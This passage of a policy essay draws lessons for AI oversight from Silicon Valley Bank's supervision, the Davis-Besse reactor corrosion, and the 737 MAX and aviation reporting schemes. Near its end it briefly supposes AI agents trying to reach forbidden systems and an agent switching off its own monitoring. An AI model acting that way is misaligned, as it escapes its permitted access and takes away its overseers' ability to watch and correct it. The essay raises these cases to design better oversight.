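Of the 31 findings, thirteen concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to concentrate on the core financial risks that had caused the bank to fail. It added that tougher supervision or more rules alone would not ensure this. The count supports that argument, but it doesn't excuse the delay over the liquidity findings, which were about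 a core risk.

Private monitoring did no better. The bank's customers could read its public accounts and had millions of dollars at stake, yet most left their money there until they all tried to withdraw it at once.

### How much the looser rules mattered

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which the strictest rules automatically applied to banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose lighter rules for banks like Silicon Valley Bank. It had also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Examiners' scheduled hours at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew.

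The liquidity coverage ratio illustrates the effect of the change in rules. It requires a bank to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis. Neither the full nor the lighter version applied to the bank. The review estimates that under the full version, the bank would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve calculated that under the lighter version, it would have passed in both months, with a score between 102 and 103%. The older capital rules would also have cut the bank's reported capital by $1.9 billion, because they counted losses on some bonds it had not sold.

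A visible shortfall would have forced the bank to change course months earlier, though it might not have saved the bank. No 30-day standard is designed for customers trying to withdraw 85% of deposits in two days. The bank had also never undergone an official stress test, and the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government debt would fall. In its *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve concedes that stricter requirements may not have prevented the failure, but thinks they would have made the bank more resilient.

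The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objects that the review blames the 2018 reforms instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers were Federal Reserve staff who worked for only about six weeks and had the benefit of hindsight. Still, rising rates hit every American bank and most survived, so rates alone can't explain why this one failed.

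Written rules also depend on supervisors to enforce them. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed a liquidity stress test that a binding regulation required it to run. The review concludes that this broke the rule and should have led to an urgent finding, but supervisors accepted that the shortfall was merely "operational". The bank had designed the test itself, and its managers responded to the failures partly by switching to gentler assumptions. The liquidity coverage ratio is harder to weaken in this way because regulators set its assumptions. Under SB 53, AI developers are in much the same position as the bank was with its stress test, because they write their own safety frameworks.

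### Capture and the safeguards against it

The Federal Reserve found no unethical behaviour by the bank's supervisors, but deference can do harm even when no one behaves unethically. In a 2009 report for the New York Fed, the Columbia University professor David Beim described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and avoided disagreeing with colleagues.

The rotation study offers mixed evidence for the common suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for one. Its 2012 version found that capture by the industry explained some of the difference between states. The 2013 version traced leniency to state officials' concern for the local economy and to their smaller resources, and found no evidence that hopes of a bank job made them lenient.

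*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, who also worked on that study, tracked job moves directly using a large sample of public CVs. More supervisors left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, the opposite of what one would expect if banks hired people as a reward for leniency. The researchers think that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth more when supervisors are strict. That is reassuring about jobs being used as bribes, but if the explanation is right, officials have a reason to like complicated rules. Average flows also can't show whether a particular examiner went easy on a future employer.

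American law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave government, from working for a bank they recently supervised. Agencies also move lead examiners between banks every few years and restrict their investments. Horizontal reviews, which compare several banks, help too, because a team that sees only one bank easily comes to admire it. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, wrote in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that many supervisory teams before the 2008 crisis believed their own bank was above average. Agencies then added committees to improve consistency across teams, but this made supervision slower and less independent. The search for consensus that delayed action on Silicon Valley Bank may partly be a side effect of this change.

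Checking the supervisors is also hard. In 2022 the Board's staff rated the San Francisco office's supervision of large banks "Strong", the highest grade, and praised the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank, even though the same staff had helped make the decisions they were grading.

Regulatory capture could be worse in AI than in banking. A bank examiner who wants to leave government can choose among thousands of banks, so a one-year ban on working for one of them is a mild restriction. An AI examiner would have only about five leading developers to choose from, and a single office might supervise all five.

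### The narrowing of supervision in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the bank agencies have moved towards the view that examiners were trying to do too much. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, planned to cut the Board's supervision staff from nearly 500 to about 350 by the end of 2026. PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026) reported in June that she had completed a reorganisation of the unit. Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, describes a further restructuring into five regions and a plan to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply. An earlier increase in size thresholds delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank.

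The agencies have also raised the standard of proof. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) tells Federal Reserve examiners to base a safety finding only on a "significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances, or on significant harm that has already happened. A formal enforcement action for unsafe practices requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm. Examiners should generally let a bank's internal auditors confirm that it has fixed a problem, and should conduct horizontal reviews of large banks only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. If a bank finds a flaw itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally make only a non-binding observation.

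The OCC and FDIC adopted a similar approach in August 2026. Their joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), lets them treat a practice as unsafe only if it departs from accepted standards of prudence and either threatens the deposit insurance fund or has done, or is likely to do, material financial harm. A finding requires only a lower probability of harm or a significant breach of law. But the agencies define material harm narrowly, as harm that would leave a bank no longer viable or cost the insurance fund money.

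Supporters told the two agencies that many findings had little to do with financial risk, and that examiners had been privately setting policy for individual banks when it belonged in public rules. They also said clearer standards would help banks appeal decisions. Opponents replied that poor procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, that the 2008 crisis showed how far rules can lag behind what banks do, and that bankers might now pursue profits at the expense of controls. PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision Division* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Federal Reserve of "recycling its pre-2008 financial crisis playbook". Bowman argues that the old system imposed unnecessary costs on banks and their customers.

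The two agencies believe their new standard would have allowed findings against Silicon Valley Bank during 2022, because anyone could foresee that interest rates might rise considerably. That is plausible, but examiners issued such a finding in November 2022 under the looser standard, and it achieved nothing. The examiners' main failure was waiting for more evidence, and a higher standard of proof encourages them to wait.

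The Federal Reserve's new guidance tells supervisors not to give management more weight than other subjects, which looks especially unhelpful. When supervisors lowered the bank's overall rating in August 2022, management was the only one of the six subjects they rated less than satisfactory, so under the new guidance they might have had to leave the overall rating alone. On the other hand, supervisors had put off a stronger message about liquidity until after a horizontal review planned for 2023. With fewer such reviews, they would have had one less reason to wait.

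The OCC and FDIC rule is a binding regulation that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Future leaders of those agencies would normally need a new round of public comment to repeal it. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has comparable standards in guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve could make these changes without formal rulemaking, so a later vice chair could reverse them with another memo. An AI supervisor with wide discretion would face the same risk, since a new administration could weaken it without asking Congress.

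### What banks have and AI developers lack

Bank supervisors work with measures of risk that nearly everyone accepts and with a long record of losses. More than 450 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and economists can study how much capital each one had beforehand. Frontier AI has no such record and no agreed measure of risk. Even with unusual access, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Nobody could repeat Hirtle's study with only five developers, so it would be very hard to show that an AI supervisor was making companies safer.

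Even accepted measures can mislead. One standard indicator made Silicon Valley Bank's funding look stable because it counted large uninsured deposits as reliable. AI benchmarks deserve at least as much suspicion as bank indicators.

The lack of measures matters most for the standard of proof. Suppose Congress copied the new banking standard and let AI supervisors require a correction only if they could show that material harm was reasonably foreseeable. Examiners who found that a company's software missed a third of its agents' attempts to reach forbidden systems would have measured the flaw precisely, but they would have no past losses from which to estimate the harm, so the company could dispute almost any figure they gave. AI supervisors would have to act on weaker evidence than bank examiners do, which makes arbitrary decisions more likely. A sensible compromise would let them demand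 cheap and reversible fixes, such as restoring a setting, on modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence before they could delay a release.

In banking, the government can also limit the harm after supervision fails. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the government promised to protect all its depositors, including the uninsured ones. No official could undo the harm from an engineered virus in this way, so slow supervision could do far more harm in AI than it did in banking.

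### Carrying bank-style buffers over to AI

Mehta's 2026 proposal tries to supply some of the missing measures for models that developers use internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international capital and liquidity rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Companies would report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups of specialists who could prepare defences.

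A second layer would work more like a capital rule. Mehta combines the compute-based risk score with the total hours testers have spent attacking a model and a score for how robustly the model stays aligned with its developer's intentions. Faster growth in capability would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, just as riskier loans require a bank to hold more capital. For example, if the rule required 1,000 hours of attack testing for each point of risk, a model scoring 5 would need 5,000 hours and its successor, scoring 15, would need 15,000.

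Automatic triggers address what went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, because the company would have to act without waiting for officials to reach a consensus. But it is difficult to choose the numbers that set off the triggers. Mehta would test the system in exercises, which is sensible when there are no past disasters to learn from, but an exercise can only include dangers somebody has imagined.

The comparison between testing hours and bank capital also has a weakness. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, including causes that no examiner thought of, but a company could test for 15,000 hours, miss the one flaw that mattered, and be no better protected than if it hadn't tested at all. Measures that limit the damage from any failure, such as keeping AI agents off the open internet or requiring developers to hold money in reserve for victims, come closer to what capital does for a bank.

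## What nuclear power and aviation show about inspection and delegation

Reactor engineers rely on defence in depth, which works much like a bank's capital buffer. They put several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public, so one can fail without causing a disaster. In a typical American plant, these are the metal tubes around the fuel, a thick steel vessel that holds the fuel and cooling water, and a containment building. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants and keeps inspectors at every one, so its record is a good test of how well rules and close inspection work together.

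### What a licence requires and what inspectors do

Before starting up a reactor, a company must show that the design can survive a list of possible accidents, and it must pass safety and environmental reviews. The licence sets numerical limits for daily operation. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for example, the cooling system could lose no more than 1 gallon a minute through unidentified leaks. If the operator found any leak through the vessel, it had to shut the reactor down within 36 hours. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the original licences last 40 years and the NRC has been extending them by 20.

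The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at plants since 1978 and says each plant has at least two. They read the control room's logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check whether the operator fixes the faults it records. To keep the inspectors independent, the agency discourages them from socialising with plant employees and moves them after at most seven years.

Since 2000 the Reactor Oversight Process has turned what inspectors find into a graded response. It replaced a system that many people considered inconsistent and too subjective, according to a commissioner's vote published by the NRC. Officials give each finding a colour, and for many findings the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. POWER Magazine gives the meaning of each colour:

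| Colour | Safety significance | Added chance of core damage per year | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million | Continues ordinary inspections |
| White | Low to moderate | Up to 1 in 100,000 | Adds an inspection of the problem |
| Yellow | Substantial | Up to 1 in 10,000 | Adds a broader inspection |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 | Examines the whole plant and involves senior officials |

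Indicators that operators report, such as unplanned shutdowns, also get colours. Officials then place each reactor in one of the five columns of the NRC's *Action Matrix*. A reactor with only green results stays in the first column. A white result normally moves it to the second, a yellow one to the third and a red one to the fourth. A reactor in the fifth may not operate. Companies can therefore predict roughly how officials will respond to a finding, which partly answers the worry that supervisors with discretion will act arbitrarily.

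The NRC can also suspend or revoke a licence, but it rarely does. GAO counted only one order to shut down an operating plant in the agency's first 28 years. The NRC issued it in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor vessel saw the tube tip sideways because the steel that should have held it was gone. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack and eaten a pineapple-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the pressurised water, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

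The signs had been there for years. GAO reports that unidentified leakage ran at about 0.06 gallons a minute until 1998, when it rose to as much as 0.8. After a repair in 1999, it settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times the old rate but far below the legal limit. Workers cleaned acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. A company official said that in 2000 he showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember them but told GAO he wouldn't have thought them significant.

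The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded in September 2002 that the agency and the company could have prevented the damage. It blamed three failures: the plant, the industry and the NRC hadn't learned from leaks elsewhere, the plant had neglected safety, and the NRC hadn't connected the information it already had. GAO reached similar conclusions. The resident inspectors didn't know what the acid and rust might mean, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues, some of whom might have known. The regional office had vacancies and was busy with plants that it considered worse.

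The rating system made this harder to correct. Davis-Besse had received only green ratings, the best of four colours, under the new process, and good performers got less scrutiny. Inspectors also had instructions to leave minor matters out of their reports, so the leaks disappeared from the written record. After the discovery, the NRC rated the failure red, the worst colour.

This complicates the case for assigning officials to a single AI company so that they notice what is unusual there. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had years to learn what was normal, but as the cleaning became routine, unusual conditions began to look normal to them.

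The NRC nearly shut the reactor down earlier. After dangerous cracks were found at another plant in 2001, it asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. It told the NRC that an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Officials drafted a shutdown order but agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February.

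The NRC's Inspector General concluded that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would act. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected these conclusions on behalf of the whole Commission, replying that the expert staff had unanimously found the short delay safe, that the cracks turned out as the staff had predicted, and that nobody had known about the hole.

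Meserve was right about the cracks, but the risk estimate left out the hole, so it was little use for deciding whether the reactor was safe. GAO's consultants thought it also understated the risk from the problems officials knew about, and even so it exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC later calculated that the lid might have lasted another two to thirteen months from mid-February. If it had only two months left, running the reactor until FirstEnergy's preferred date would have used up more than two-thirds of that time.

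The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, the largest fine in its history, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The two-year shutdown and repairs cost about $640 million, so other operators probably learned more from that cost than from the fines. The NRC required better inspections of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise corrosion. It first rejected GAO's advice to look for early signs that companies' safety management was declining, because it thought this came too close to running the plants. It later changed its reviews to look for a weakening commitment to safety.

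The system worked better at Palo Verde in Arizona. Indicators and inspectors' findings revealed a decline there, and all three reactors then spent more than four years under closer oversight. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, praised this response, though it thought the process was too slow to restore standards at struggling plants.

### Whether nuclear rules cost too much

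Many people think the NRC's main failing is that its regulation is too expensive. If rules make nuclear power too costly, utilities burn more coal and gas, and the air pollution causes deaths that accident reports don't include. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent about $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one application for design approval. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour for its review, so a slow review costs them more. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) proposes cutting or abolishing these fees and funding the agency from general taxation.

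Safety rules explain only part of the cost of nuclear plants. Two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and started seven years late. Incomplete designs, poor project management and the main contractor's bankruptcy were major causes. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for several reasons, including safety rules and falling productivity on building sites.

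In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to revise its rules. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one 553-page proposal. In November 2026 the agency also limited its independent committee of safety experts to novel or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senior Democrats Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 27 rulemakings under the order and asked whether anyone had assessed their combined effect on safety. The Energy Innovation Reform Project also wants a more efficient NRC, but prefers narrow changes to sweeping ones.

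The reforms cover inspection as well as licensing. In March 2026 the Commission approved changes that cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38% while keeping two resident inspectors at each plant, according to NRC (2026). At a typical site with two reactors, the cut would reduce inspection from 2,012 hours a year, about one person's full-time work, to about 1,250.

King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, based the case for cutting inspections on 25 years of data. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns by about half. This is good evidence that plants have become safer, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the inspections the agency is now cutting.

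King also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion. This may be reasonable, since many plants have since installed lids made of more crack-resistant alloys, but the NRC also asked few questions at Davis-Besse because of a good record. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance. That change looks riskier because a similar filter kept the Davis-Besse leaks out of the reports.

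In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) approved most of the proposed changes but warned that so many at once might make oversight reactive. Marzano wanted to keep a team inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems, and the Commission kept a smaller version every three years, according to the NRC. Marzano also argued for annual engineering team inspections, but another NRC document shows that the Commission moved them from every year to every three years.

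The NRC is also handing some tests to plant operators. By 2028, operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own guards, while officials observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Aviation regulators have delegated much more to companies.

### How manufacturers check their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an airliner's design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built there. The FAA lets people outside the government do much of the checking. In a 2004 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated that they did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

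Since 2009 the FAA has authorised Boeing to have some of its own employees make findings for the agency. Boeing pays and promotes them, but in this part of their work they are supposed to represent the government. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes there were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

The FAA has practical reasons for delegating this work. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking it all back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know their designs better than any official could. The results looked excellent for years, since no passenger on an American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018.

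### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of a 1960s design, with larger engines that tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor wrongly indicated the nose was too high, MCAS could push it down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

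Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but didn't update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. The Transportation Department's Inspector General later found that the FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. As at Davis-Besse, information held by some of the regulator's staff didn't reach the colleagues who most needed it.

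At first the FAA kept responsibility for some of the most sensitive checks, but it later delegated more of them to Boeing, including work on MCAS. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, so it had a strong financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and officials who didn't know it had been made more powerful agreed. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault in about four seconds, but in an early simulator test one of its own pilots had taken more than ten and called the result catastrophic.

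Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway tail stabilizer and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but officials thought the reminder would reduce the risk enough until the new software was ready. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a MAX, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

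The investigators blamed other failures besides delegation. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the crew's handling of the emergency. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found cases where FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request. Better-informed officials would not have helped much in those cases, because the managers had already been told of the danger.

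### Delegation after the 2020 law

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must approve the employees a manufacturer chooses for delegated work and may fine a company that interferes with them. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot. Before the FAA delegates a check on a critical design feature, it must itself review the assumptions about how pilots will respond, a requirement that directly addresses the ten seconds in the simulator.

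The next failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing's workers had opened the panel for a repair, did not record the work, and closed the panel without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's audits.

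Ending delegation hadn't prevented this. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, so a government inspector had certified this one. But an inspector checking a finished aircraft can't see bolts behind a cabin wall, and the paperwork didn't show that anyone had removed them. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and sending more inspectors into the factories.

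In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years, so delegation remains in place in 2026. That September it also let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching production. That is a sensible use of their time after the missing bolts. But in the same month the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a colleague with delegated authority to approve a MAX that the colleague thought broke the rules. The allegation suggests that such pressure continued after Congress prohibited it in 2020.

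### What people report when punishment is limited

Aviation also has the longest experience with protecting people who admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington descended too early after its crew misread their instructions. It hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

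The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe incidents to NASA through the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA's analysts remove the names before sharing what they learn.

People who report events to NASA get limited protection. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

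The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. This volume alone doesn't prove that fear of punishment had kept people silent, since flying also increased. The counts also don't measure how often a problem happens, because people choose what to report and some write mainly to protect themselves. Once NASA has removed the names, nobody can go back to the reporter to check a detail.

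Denmark provides a clearer test. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers immunity for mistakes they reported promptly, and made it an offence not to report them. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft passing too close to each other roughly tripled, so most of the increase came from less serious events. Because the law introduced immunity and the penalty together, immunity can't be credited with all of the increase. But the result suggests that a government can get many more reports by protecting people who report and punishing those who don't.

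These schemes mainly protect individuals from officials, but an employee may be more afraid of the employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure. An FAA promise not to suspend a licence would not have helped them much.

### What carries over to AI

| Case | Rule | Form of watching | Failure | Repair |
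|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | A licence that limited leaks | Resident inspectors and coloured ratings | Inspectors saw the signs but not what they meant | Better inspections of reactor lids, more training and closer attention to safety culture |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | Approval of the design | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Key officials did not know that MCAS had become stronger | New software and the 2020 law |
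| Door panel, 2024 | Approved production methods and records | Boeing's checks, FAA audits and a final FAA inspection | Workers left out bolts and made no record | A production cap and more inspectors in factories |
| TWA crash, 1974 | Flight procedures | Reports that stayed inside each airline | One airline's warning did not reach another | Confidential reports to NASA |

Officials could oversee the few leading AI developers without delegating, but most of the experts work for those companies. The 2020 law suggests that company staff could repeat familiar tests while officials judge new dangers and the assumptions behind the safeguards. For example, if a developer assumes that its employees will stop a misbehaving agent within a minute, officials should test that before relying on it. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and officials should require a new assessment whenever a developer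 does the same with a model.

The stakes also justify more inspection than nuclear plants get. A team of fifteen officials at each AI developer would put in about fifteen times as many hours a year as the NRC's old baseline for a typical site. But Davis-Besse shows that more hours won't help if the people on site don't recognise what they see. AI supervisors would need a regular way to show small oddities, including those within legal limits, to specialists who also know the other developers.

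The coloured ratings are much harder to copy. A reactor's design changes slowly, and engineers can draw on more than 4,000 reactor-years of experience to estimate how much a broken pump adds to the risk of an accident. AI has no comparable record, and developers replace their models within months, so a limit based on one model's normal behaviour may be of little use for the next. An AI regulator could still publish a scale of escalating responses, but officials would have to use their judgement to decide where each company belongs on it.

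Physical sites also help inspectors. A resident inspector can walk up to a rusty pipe, while copies of an AI model may run in many data centres at once. Searchable logs partly make up for this, but an agent may be able to switch off its own monitoring.

Confidential reporting would be easy to try because it needs neither a safety standard nor a licence. In an AI version, reports would have to go to a recipient with no power to punish, and the people making them would need protection from employers as well as officials. It would also have to cover engineers outside the safety team, whom California's special whistleblower protection leaves out. Anonymity would be difficult. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake on the same approach, but there are only five leading AI developers, so readers could easily identify the company, and perhaps the engineer, from a detailed account of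 an unusual failure.
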